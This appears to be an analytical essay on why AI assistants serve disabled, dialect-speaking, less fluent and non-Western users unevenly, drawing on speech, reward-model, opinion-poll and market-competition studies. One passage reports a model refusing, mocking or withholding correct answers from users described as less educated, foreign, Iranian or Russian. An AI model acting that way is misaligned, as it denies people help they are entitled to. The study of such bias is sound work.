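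The results don't obviously follow revenue. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that Microsoft gives away, did better than GPT-4o and Command-A, which their makers sold to businesses. Larger models were generally more accurate, but not reliably better in tone or free of stereotypes. Taheri and colleagues cite earlier research in which disabled people found models' explanations of ableism "cold, calculated, and condescending". A condescending tone is unlikely to save a company money, so the model's training text and raters are more plausible causes of it.

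### Many small groups

Serving disabled people is expensive mainly because their needs vary so much. A labelled button doesn't help someone who stutters, and a voice assistant that waits through pauses doesn't help someone who signs. One person can also have several needs. Eight of the 12 participants in Taheri and colleagues' study reported more than one kind of disability.

Even people with dysarthria fall into many groups. *CANDOR* (2026) combines recordings of dysarthric speech in several languages, but it has data for only 33 of the 90 combinations of language and medical condition it lists. Error rates can also differ widely between people with the same severity label. The services Alsayegh and Masood tested got an average of 49% of words wrong for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 78% for another.

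But one model can serve several of these groups. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of the project's recordings. The table shows the share of characters the model got wrong on 41 new speakers, alongside *CANDOR*'s count of the people the project had recorded.

| Condition | People recorded | Errors before training | Errors after training |
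|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 420 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| ALS | 311 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 240 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Down syndrome | 165 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Stroke | 97 | 20.6% | 8.6% |

The estimates are rough, especially for stroke, which had only four test speakers. Still, errors fell in every group, so a company doesn't need a separate model for each condition. In a larger test with new sentences, training removed 20% of errors for the speakers Whisper had transcribed most accurately and 41% for those it had transcribed least accurately. But the trained model still got 31% of characters wrong for the least accurately transcribed group. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several changes that didn't affect the average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

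A rough calculation shows how dividing users into subgroups with different needs affects a company's decision to serve them. Alsayegh and Masood put the prevalence of dysarthria at 170 people per 100,000, or about 580,000 Americans. Suppose half of them speak clearly enough for existing products, and one in twenty of the rest would pay $20 a month for better recognition. That would bring in about $3.5 million a year before the cost of answering their queries, and repay a hypothetical fixed cost of $5 million in a year and a half. A subgroup a tenth of that size, with needs that cost another $5 million to meet, would take more than 14 years to repay it.

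### Who pays for the recordings

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft support the Speech Accessibility Project. They get the data first. Other organisations can then use it, including commercially, if they sign an agreement. The five rivals share a cost that each might have declined to pay alone. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the supporters, but they can also sign the agreement.

According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions*, a participant earns $180 in Amazon vouchers for recording 600 samples, and a caregiver who helps can earn up to $90. At those rates, paying the nearly 2,000 people who enrolled in the first phases, and a caregiver for each, would take at most $540,000, less than a dollar for each American with dysarthria. Mentors, transcription and secure storage must add a good deal, but the total is probably still small for five of the world's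 richest companies. Companies could have afforded such a collection years earlier, so a lack of expected revenue doesn't fully explain the delay.

The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that Microsoft had used its recordings to improve its commercial speech service, with accuracy gains of 18% to 60% depending on the speaker's disability. Microsoft also checked that the new data did not worsen recognition of typical speech. This is sensible engineering, but it means that improvements for disabled speakers must not come at the expense of the service most customers already get.

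The project has left people out too. It recorded only adults speaking English, and state privacy laws kept residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington from taking part. Because it began with people who have Parkinson's disease, they supplied 73% of the training audio in the 2025 competition. By May 2026, it was recruiting people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

### When accessible features sell widely

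Features that help disabled people often appeal to everyone else. People watch captioned videos on trains with the sound off, and drivers use voice control to keep their hands on the wheel. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) quotes Alan Schwarz, an editor at Forbes, who calls accessibility "a bustling frontier of innovation, impact and profit". Products built for a mass market can also help disabled people. Taheri and colleagues cite research describing how disabled people adopted voice assistants "by accident". When most customers want the same feature, a disabled user gets it without having to cover its fixed cost.

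This argument doesn't work for features that few other people want. Few hearing people need an assistant that understands sign language, and a speech recogniser tuned to severe dysarthria does little for a typical speaker. A mass-market version may also be good enough for most customers but not for those who depend on it. Someone watching a comedy on a train can ignore a wrong word in a caption, but a deaf patient reading captions of a doctor's instructions may not be able to.

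Sometimes what disabled people need annoys other customers. An assistant that waits three seconds before replying would interrupt fewer people who stutter, but most users would find it slow. If a company picks a single delay to suit the average user, it will choose a short one. Letting each person set the delay would cost little, so a company that offers no such setting has probably not thought of it or not considered it worth an engineer's time.

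### Reward models and African American Language

Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge text in this variety as well as text in what the paper calls White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 requests from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to convert the requests and answers into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

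All 17 reward models chose the better answer less often after the text was converted into African American Language. Their average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The largest drop was seven percentage points. The average drop is much smaller than the gap reported for low-resource languages, where reward models did no better than chance, but some of the errors could be serious. For example, one model preferred a refusal when asked for a partner's PIN in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that supplied a number when the request was in African American Language.

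The reward models also gave the converted answers lower scores, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This may be partly because the conversion was clumsy. Speakers had judged the grammar rules accurate, but they rated the respelled text only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from Twitter, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts were a poor match for what reward models normally score because they were not answers to requests. The evidence that the models generally score the dialect lower is therefore weaker than the evidence that they judge it less accurately.

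Even when the request was in African American Language, all 17 reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher. Since training with a weak penalty turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour, an assistant trained on such a model might almost never reply in the dialect. Some speakers wouldn't mind. In a study cited by Mire and colleagues, speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Other speakers have described the frustration of changing how they talk to get better results from a machine. A company can't tell which kind of reply its own users would prefer without asking them.

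### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the person asking before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, changing the biography but not the questions. GPT-4, Llama 3-8B and an early Claude Opus all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. Accuracy fell most when the biography described someone with both.

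Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time, and some imitated broken English. It also withheld information about nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks from some users whose biographies said they came from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

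Few people give an assistant a biography of themselves, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the invented biographies may have exaggerated the effect. However, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations can build up similar information. The three models tested are also long out of date, and newer studies have mostly examined how users write rather than the information a model has about them.

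*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 on general-knowledge questions in different styles of English. It answered 85.7% correctly in the original wording, but 73.7% in a version associated with French speakers and 68.8% in one associated with Arabic speakers. Heavy typing errors in the original wording lowered its accuracy by only about five points. Some of the drop between styles could come from rewording that made the questions unclear even to a human. If the effect is real, deaf people who learned English after a sign language may face it too.

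In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a similar gap in writing tasks. They created 190,911 variants of real users' requests at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models imitated the user's vocabulary and way of organising an argument, though not their spelling mistakes. The least fluent requests received substantially worse answers than the most fluent, which is a poor result for someone who wants help with a job application because they find it hard to write one.

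These newer results show that the problem with less fluent English persists in models released after 2024, but not whether current assistants still withhold correct answers because of who a user appears to be.

### Telling the causes apart

Lack of revenue best explains neglect where help is costly and would benefit few other customers, as with sign languages and severe dysarthria. It doesn't explain unlabelled buttons well, because labels cost little to add and large customers ask for them. Companies have more likely overlooked these buttons. Blind users report improvements, which is consistent with companies fixing such faults once they notice them. The two causes can overlap, because companies notice complaints from their largest customers first.

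Revenue is also a weak explanation for the results on African American Language. Some of the 17 reward models came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit with no subscribers. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the public preference datasets behind the models, which may partly explain their lower accuracy on the dialect. Rater bias is another possible explanation, since earlier research found that tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled offensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suspect the training text and the raters. They suggest that non-expert raters may reward answers that match their mistaken beliefs, and that training may teach a model to withhold answers from users who seem likely to misunderstand them.

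A company could separate these causes by running the same tests on its model before and after reward training. A gap that exists before reward training must come from earlier stages, including the pretraining text. If the gap appears only afterwards, the company could ask speakers of African American Language to judge the same answers and see whether their choices differ from the original raters'. Collecting 5,000 new comparisons would cost $3,500 at 70 cents each, the top of the range for the *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators.

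## Whose values assistants express, and whether markets explain it

Comparing a model before and after reward training can also help show where its values come from, provided researchers can measure them. They usually do this by giving the model multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. They record the probability the model assigns to each answer, then compare those probabilities with the shares of people in different groups who chose each answer. A model's "values" in this sense are the answers it is likely to give, whether or not it has opinions of its own.

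### Scoring a model against a poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had asked Americans. For each question, they scored how well a model matched a group:

match = 1 − distance ÷ (number of answers − 1)

The distance (the 1-Wasserstein distance) is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one set of responses into the other. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always gives the next answer, "A fair amount", is one step away and has a match of 0.67, while a model that always answers "Not at all" is three steps away and has a match of 0.

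Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, and it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The table applies the formula above to that question, treating the two options as the only possible answers.

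| Respondents | Share choosing a strong economy | Distance from the model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The model is closest to the Americans, but it doesn't represent them well either. About two in five Americans chose the economy, and the model almost never did.

### What survey tests can miss

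Rephrasing survey questions or their answer options can significantly change a model's answers, according to research described in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026). Santurkar and colleagues' main results held when they changed the instructions and the order of the answer options. An average over hundreds of questions is therefore more trustworthy than any single answer.

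A model can also match a group's opinions by accident. Suppose one group splits evenly on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80 to 20. A model that guesses at random will match the first group perfectly and the second at only 0.7. Models that spread their answers widely will therefore tend to resemble the groups that disagree most among themselves.

The larger problem is that people rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones. Developers often train assistants not to take sides on contentious subjects, yet the models in the OpenAI and AI21 tests refused as few as 1% to 2% of the poll questions.

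Asking a model to describe its own behaviour doesn't solve this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour and found that a model's own description predicted its behaviour less well than other models' descriptions of themselves did (0.24 against 0.35 on the study's measure of fit).

### The first opinion studies

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. Every group matched the American public as a whole better than any of the models did. The table shows the match by family income for an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained and for two models that the companies had tuned using human feedback.

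| Annual family income | OpenAI's davinci, pretraining only | OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tuned | AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.813 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.790 | 0.698 | 0.802 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.795 |
| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.781 | 0.705 | 0.791 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's pretrained model, davinci, was closest to the poorest Americans, and its tuned model was closest to the richest. This is consistent with companies tuning their models for the people who pay most, but AI21 also sells to businesses, and its tuned model still matched the poorest group best. The differences by income are also small. OpenAI's tuned model matched the richest group only 0.016 better than the poorest, while it matched every group at least 0.069 worse than davinci did.

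Most of that overall decline probably comes from reward training exaggerating the majority's views. For example, text-davinci-003 expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which is more uniform than typical liberal opinion. Its answers on religion were still closer to those of conservatives. None of the nine models matched the views of people over 65, widowed people or frequent worshippers well.

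Durmus and colleagues found that the answers Anthropic's model gave were closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open-weight models at different stages of training, using 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries. Post-training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia. This shift happened after pretraining, so pretraining can't be its only cause.

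### Advice from newer models

More recent research has looked at advice as well as poll answers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since followed by newer models. One dilemma set a career against a parent's wishes. The questions came from imaginary users in ten countries. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (putting family or community first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

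Jeripity Venkata then converted results from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to the same scale and compared them with these scores. For example, Indian attitudes to gender roles came out at 2.08, so career advice to an Indian woman that scored 3.9 would be 1.82 points more individualist than the survey result.

| Comparison | Average gap (positive means more individualist than the survey) |
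|---|---|
| All answers | +0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.46 |
| Users in Nigeria | +1.85 |
| Users in India | +0.82 |
| Users in Germany | +0.68 |
| Users in Japan | −0.43 |

The size of the overall gap is doubtful because a 3 for a piece of advice may not mean the same as a 3 for a country's attitude to divorce, and because the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). Comparisons between countries and models are more informative. The advice was nearly as far from German opinion as from Indian opinion, so "Western" doesn't fully describe its slant. It also treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than they appear in the survey, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text.

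The gap varied widely by subject. It was about 1.8 points for arranged marriages and for women's careers after marriage, but close to zero for a choice between religion and a career. When an employee wanted to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey results suggested.

A more recent OpenAI model leans modestly toward Democrats. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on much the same Pew questions, and its answers scored 0.709 for similarity to Democrats' answers and 0.662 for similarity to Republicans'. The study also found that fine-tuning a model on left-leaning material changed its answers about guns and family life, even when the material was about music. A company could therefore shift a model's politics without intending to or noticing.

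### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same method to seven open reward models from 2023. Each model scored every possible answer to a poll question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two answers.

The reward models were closest to Southerners and to people with less formal education. People with family incomes under $30,000 also ranked consistently high. The seven models put income groups in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. They agreed much less on the order of education groups (0.42) and ethnic groups (0.30).

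How closely a reward model matched a group depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the international dataset described earlier, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group rarely brought it closer to that group.

If reward training always favoured profitable customers, these reward models should have been closest to wealthier people. But they came mostly from universities and open-source projects, so they are weak evidence about the private ones that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A reward model's preferences also don't always carry over to the assistant trained with it. When Ryan and colleagues tested a reward model called Starling on 554 Reddit questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States, but the assistant trained with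 it did not show the same bias.

### What business customers want

The commercial explanation rests on businesses' desire to avoid embarrassment. In *Autocompleting inequality* (*Journal of Digital Social Research*, 2025), Zajko argues that commercial imperatives are the most important values behind alignment. Zajko examined documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published between 2022 and 2024, and concluded that "safety" often means the safety of the company deploying a model. Companies worry, for example, that a McDonald's chatbot might recommend Burger King. They also remember Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw after users taught it to produce racist messages in 2016.

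Commercial incentives can explain why assistants refuse to write racial slurs, but so can a belief that slurs are wrong. The documents Zajko studied contain the companies' rules and the reasons they gave in public. They can't show what a company would have done if behaving decently had lost it money.

A second commercial influence is easier to see because companies write it into their rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the version that OpenAI summarised for the public, a model prioritises instructions from OpenAI, then from the developer who builds a product on it, and then from the user. By default, the model should be objective and avoid pushing an agenda. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, developers can override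 this default, though OpenAI forbids them to deceive users intentionally.

Anthropic's rules for Claude distinguish between Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the rules generally place Anthropic's interests above those of operators and users. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always follow the rules.

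An airline could tell its assistant never to discuss religion. A passenger who asks it for help with prayer times on a long flight may then be refused, and can't easily change the setting. But a mosque could build a product on the same model that answers from an Islamic point of view. This arrangement gives influence to whoever builds the product, so it helps a minority only if somebody builds one for them.

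Companies may also avoid controversy in the countries that matter most to them. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of Nazis and British kings because Google had tuned it to add variety. After a backlash, much of it from American conservatives, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for about half the year. OpenAI had earlier announced a similar method for its image model, DALL-E 3. In August 2024, Zajko asked DALL-E 3 for a portrait of a veterinarian 40 times, and the results were as racially uniform as those OpenAI had published to illustrate the original problem. OpenAI may have weakened the method to avoid a similar backlash, but Zajko could not confirm this.

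### What each explanation predicts

Commercial motives compete with several other explanations for a model's values, and they do not all predict the same thing.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Business buyers want inoffensive answers | Companies that sell mainly to businesses produce more restrained assistants |
| Operators configure assistants for their own customers | One model expresses different values in different products |
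| Companies avoid controversy in their largest markets | Answers stay near the middle of opinion there and change after a backlash |
| Pretraining text | The slant exists before post-training and suits societies with plenty of text |
| Raters' backgrounds | Post-training moves the model towards the people who supplied the ratings |
| Developers' convictions | The model follows the company's written principles, even when customers dislike them |
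| Law and political pressure | Values change when laws or governments do |

Researchers have partly tested the first prediction, though not on purpose. Anthropic depends heavily on business customers, while OpenAI has far more ordinary users. Yet Jeripity Venkata found almost no difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 in how individualist their advice was. This is only indirect evidence, because an assistant can be individualist and still be careful not to offend. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned their deferential advice about managers from human-resources guides, though such advice would please an employer paying for the assistant.

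No one has tested the operator explanation this way. Jeripity Venkata measured the models' defaults by using them without any operator's instructions. A researcher could learn more by putting the same dilemmas to a bank's helpdesk chatbot, a school's AI tutor and the ordinary ChatGPT app.

Fear of controversy is a better explanation for what companies did about images than for the poll results. A company trying to offend as few Americans as possible would not have released a model that almost always approved of a Democratic president. A company competing for Indian users would also have no obvious commercial reason to advise them against arranged marriages.

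The evidence for the influence of pretraining text is stronger. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* cites a 2024 study that linked about 44% of GPT-4o's ability to reflect a society's values to digital resources. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested for hidden prejudice by showing models the same message in African American Language and in standard English, then measuring which personality traits and jobs the models associated with each writer. Three methods of preference training hardly changed these associations in Llama 3 8B. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more easily, so training may remove open insults while leaving the underlying associations in place.

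Pretraining text alone can't fully explain the values assistants express, because post-training also changes those values. It also can't easily explain why Claude's advice became less individualist when users wrote in their own language, while Gemini's became more individualist.

The evidence that raters explain whose opinions assistants express is mixed. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to well-educated liberals, which roughly fits the young, college-educated raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper. Almost none of those raters were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups the models matched worst. But when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF, they found no strong effect on whose opinions the Anthropic model resembled, although its raters were mostly North American. For three of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues studied most closely, the preference data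 came from GPT-4 instead of people. Those assistants still moved towards American opinion, so if raters were responsible, their influence must have come through another company's model.

Such second-hand influence is possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained small open-weight models on poll answers, controlling the share that came from each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. When one group supplied most of the answers, the models sided with it more often than its share of the answers. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The researchers then used these models to teach others through tasks that contained no explicit questions about opinions, and the new models picked up the same political lean.

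They also found that a lean can be hard to remove. Further training on balanced demonstrations restored an even split, but direct preference optimisation on equally balanced data left the models close to where they had started. Correcting a strong lean took a clear majority of answers from the other side. Recruiting a balanced group of raters may therefore not be enough to correct a lean that a company discovers late in training.

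The principles developers write for their models seem to have had limited influence, at least in 2023. Some of Anthropic's principles for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, yet it remained closest to American opinion. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's principles make Claude favour personal autonomy, but GPT-5.4 scored just as high without them.

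The influence of law and politics is the hardest to assess. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier comparison in which American models were less collectivist than Chinese ones, but the two countries differ in their text, raters and developers as well as their laws. The Gemini episode doesn't settle the matter either, because politicians and customers objected to the same pictures. A better test would be to give the same poll to versions of a model released before and after a new law, and to models released over the same period in countries without such a law.

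On present evidence, commercial caution explains what assistants refuse to say better than it explains the advice they give. The advice more likely comes from training text and post-training data. Companies choose much of the post-training data, so revenue could still influence the advice indirectly, but no study has traced a particular value to a group of paying customers.

### The case for a restrained default

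A poor match with a group's views isn't always a fault. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to treat their scores as targets, because a model that matched people perfectly would copy their prejudices, and one that adapted to each group could create echo chambers. The alternative, which OpenAI's rules are meant to produce, is a shared default that avoids taking sides and helps people reach their own decisions.

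Such a default may serve some minorities better than an assistant that mirrors their group's views. A woman in Kano might ask whether to accept a marriage her parents have arranged, perhaps because she disagrees with most people around her. An assistant that followed the average Nigerian survey answer would side with them. A restrained assistant could explain her options, discuss what she might lose with each, and ask what she wants.

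Mirroring also requires the assistant to know what a group thinks. Otherwise it can produce a stereotype, as Anthropic's model did when Durmus and colleagues asked it how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians surveyed had chosen that answer, and 42% had said it was acceptable.

However, the assistants in Jeripity Venkata's study tended to recommend autonomy in marriage. That advice might suit the woman in Kano but not her cousin, who is content with an arranged marriage and wants advice on meeting the groom's family. Even a list of options reflects somebody's judgement, since it may include consulting a lawyer but leave out talking to a respected aunt.

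Business customers dislike controversy, which gives companies a commercial reason to build restrained assistants, and this incentive could benefit a minority. But a business may think it safest to leave religion out altogether, even when a grieving user would have welcomed it.

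## Whether competition and personalisation help minority users

A grieving user whose assistant avoids religion can try another company's. If many people want the same thing, a rival has a reason to build it, so one company's neglect shouldn't matter for long. Recent theoretical work supports this argument under some assumptions and undermines it under others. The results depend mostly on what it costs to serve another group and whether any company wants that group's business.

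### When rivals all choose the same model

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market of model providers, platforms and users. Providers train models, and each platform, such as a cloud service or design app, picks one of them to offer. Users belong to types with different tastes, and each user goes to the platform whose model scores highest for their type. Platforms that tie split those users equally. A platform's payoff is the share of users it attracts, multiplied by how well its model suits them. The market is in equilibrium when no platform could raise its payoff by switching models while the others keep theirs.

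One of their examples shows how a new model can leave users worse off. It has two platforms and two groups of users, here called programmers and poets, and each group makes up half of the market.

| Model | Score with programmers | Score with poets |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Z, which arrives later | 0.91 | 0.77 |

When only X and Y exist, one platform offers X and attracts the programmers, for a payoff of 0.45 (half of 0.90). The other offers Y and attracts the poets, for a payoff of 0.40. The average user gets 0.85. When Z becomes available, the first platform switches to it because it suits programmers slightly better than X. The second could keep the poets with Y and still earn 0.40, but it switches to Z too, because the two platforms would then share all the users and it would earn 0.42. Programmers now get 0.91 instead of 0.90, poets get 0.77 instead of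 0.80, and the average falls to 0.84.

The loss is small, but the poets suffer it even though they aren't a minority. They lose the model that suited them best because their platform can earn slightly more by sharing all users with the competition than by keeping only the poets to itself.

Wei and colleagues also give a condition under which every platform settles on the majority's favourite model:

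majority's share of users ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2Γ/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the smallest margin by which the favourite outscores any other model among the majority. Γ (gamma) is the largest possible gap, in either direction, between the favourite's score and any other model's among everyone else. If Γ and ρ are equal, the right-hand side is 1 − 1/3, so a two-thirds majority is enough. If Γ is three times ρ, the majority has to be about 86%.

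This condition is too simple because it doesn't account for the number of platforms. The proof compares differences in score but leaves out that a platform which breaks away gets the whole minority to itself. Suppose the majority is 70% of users. The favourite scores 0.9 with the majority and 0.8 with the minority, while a rival model scores 0.8 and 0.9. Γ and ρ are both 0.1, so the condition holds. The table applies the paper's payoff rule to a platform deciding whether to leave the favourite.

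| Number of platforms | Payoff for staying | Payoff for breaking away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.2175 | 0.27 |

With four platforms, one does better by serving the minority. More generally, if all the scores are nearly equal, a platform gains by switching to the minority once the minority's share of the market exceeds 1 divided by the number of platforms. Two platforms can both ignore any group smaller than half the market, but with ten platforms that limit falls to a tenth. Competition therefore helps minorities in this model, but a small minority needs many competitors that are about equally good.

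A simulation by Wei and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tuned an image generator into five variants, such as one for cats and dogs and one for ships and trucks, and invented six groups of users with different tastes in pictures. Adding a variant with a new speciality made the market more diverse, but adding a strong near-copy of an existing leader made the platforms converge. Increasing the number of platforms from one to six improved users' results, though never to the best possible level.

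### Counting revenue instead of people

The model weights each group by its share of users, but it can use each group's share of revenue instead, with no other changes.

In the invented assistant from earlier, group B, most of whom don't pay, makes up 90% of users. If platforms weighted users by headcount, they would all choose group B's favourite model as long as there were fewer than ten of them. Weighted by revenue, group B counts for only 18%, so the paying group becomes the majority and group B gets its favourite only if a platform stops serving that majority. The table shows how many equally good platforms the market would need before one did so, under the nearly-equal-scores rule.

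| How group B brings in money | Platforms needed, by revenue | Platforms needed, by revenue after serving costs |
|---|---|---|
| One member in forty pays $20 | 6 | 23 |
| One in ten also buys a $5 plan | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising is added | 3 | 3 |

Group B's tastes and size are the same in each row. A cheap plan and advertising help the group more than 18 extra competitors would.

In the calculation, each platform can offer only one model. That is reasonable for a default moral outlook, since an assistant can't both recommend and discourage the same arranged marriage, but much less so for languages, because one model can speak both English and Hausa. Wei and colleagues say their approach could extend to platforms with several models, but don't work out the result. If extra models were free, a platform would offer every user's favourite and the problem would disappear.

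### When rivals' biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask whether a user can get good advice from companies that all have their own agendas. In one example, a doctor consults medical models made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

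| Drug prescribed | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A | Value to company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's drug | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| B's drug | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Company A would rather the doctor prescribed its own drug, even though it is worse for the patient. But the two companies' values average 4 for A's drug and 6 for B's, which is exactly how much each drug benefits the patient. The companies' biases cancel out because one company's gain from a sale is the other's loss.

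Suppose the doctor's preferences are the average of the companies' preferences, and the doctor tries every model and picks the best one. If that model still gives worse advice than a perfectly aligned model would, any company could win the doctor over by offering the aligned one. If none does, each company must like the present advice at least as well, and so must the average of their preferences. But that average is the doctor's own preference, and the doctor prefers the better advice, so the worse advice can't survive in equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that the same result holds for any weighted mixture of the companies' interests with no negative weights. If the mixture only roughly matches the user's interests, the user's loss is at most twice the mismatch.

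The condition fails when all the companies' interests are biased in the same direction. If every drug company gains when the doctor prescribes a pill instead of exercise, any mixture of their interests favours the pill. Similarly, if every AI company wants users to spend longer in its app, competition between them won't produce an assistant that tells people to go to bed.

Collina and colleagues tested the idea on the American opinion polls in OpinionQA. They used people's answers to represent users' interests and the answers of nine language models to represent companies' interests. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, they looked for the mixture of models that best matched the person's answers. The best mixture consistently beat the best single model, and the fit generally improved as they added models. These results are encouraging about variety among models, but a model's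 poll answers are a poor guide to what its maker wants, since a company whose assistant sounds secular may still want to sell subscriptions to churchgoers.

### One model for everybody, or one for each

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from a single user, the doctor, to many users who want different things. It compares companies that can treat each user differently, for example through an assistant with memory, to companies that must offer everyone the same model.

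Personalisation works under a set of conditions called weak market alignment. Each company's interests must divide up user by user, so that what it wants from one person doesn't depend on what another does. Each user's interests must be a weighted mixture of what the companies want from that user, with no negative weights. At least one company in the mixture must care about the user to some extent. Under these conditions, every user does about as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model that knew only what all the companies know. A company that sees a badly served user can win that person over without changing what it offers anyone else.

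If companies must offer one model to everybody, the same conditions aren't enough. Suppose there are two companies and two users, and both users want the same piece of information. The first company gains 1 point if the first user gets it, but 2 points if the second user gives up without it. The second company has the same payoffs with the two users' roles swapped. If both models withhold the information, each company gets 2 points. If either model reveals it, both users learn it and each company gets only 1. So neither company has any reason to reveal the information, and neither user gets it.

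Personalisation gives the companies a reason to end their silence. The first company can tell only the first user and collect 3 points, until the second company tells the second user. Both users are then informed, and each company gets 1 point, less than it got from silence. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Thisse and Vives, who showed that firms that can set a different price for each customer may compete away their own profits.

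Newcomers can also make a shared model worse for the people already using it. In another of the paper's examples, a company gives one user full information, then acquires a second user whom it would prefer to keep uninformed. If both must share a single model, the company stops informing either of them. Similarly, an assistant may refuse everyone's questions about drug doses because a few people might misuse the answers. With personalisation, the original users keep their guarantee whoever else joins.

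A single model can serve everyone under a stronger condition, in which some companies' interests are mixtures of users' interests and every user has some weight in at least one of those mixtures. The proofs also require either that one way of answering is best for all users, or that the model can use its first exchange to ask who the user is and adapt from there, which is a form of personalisation.

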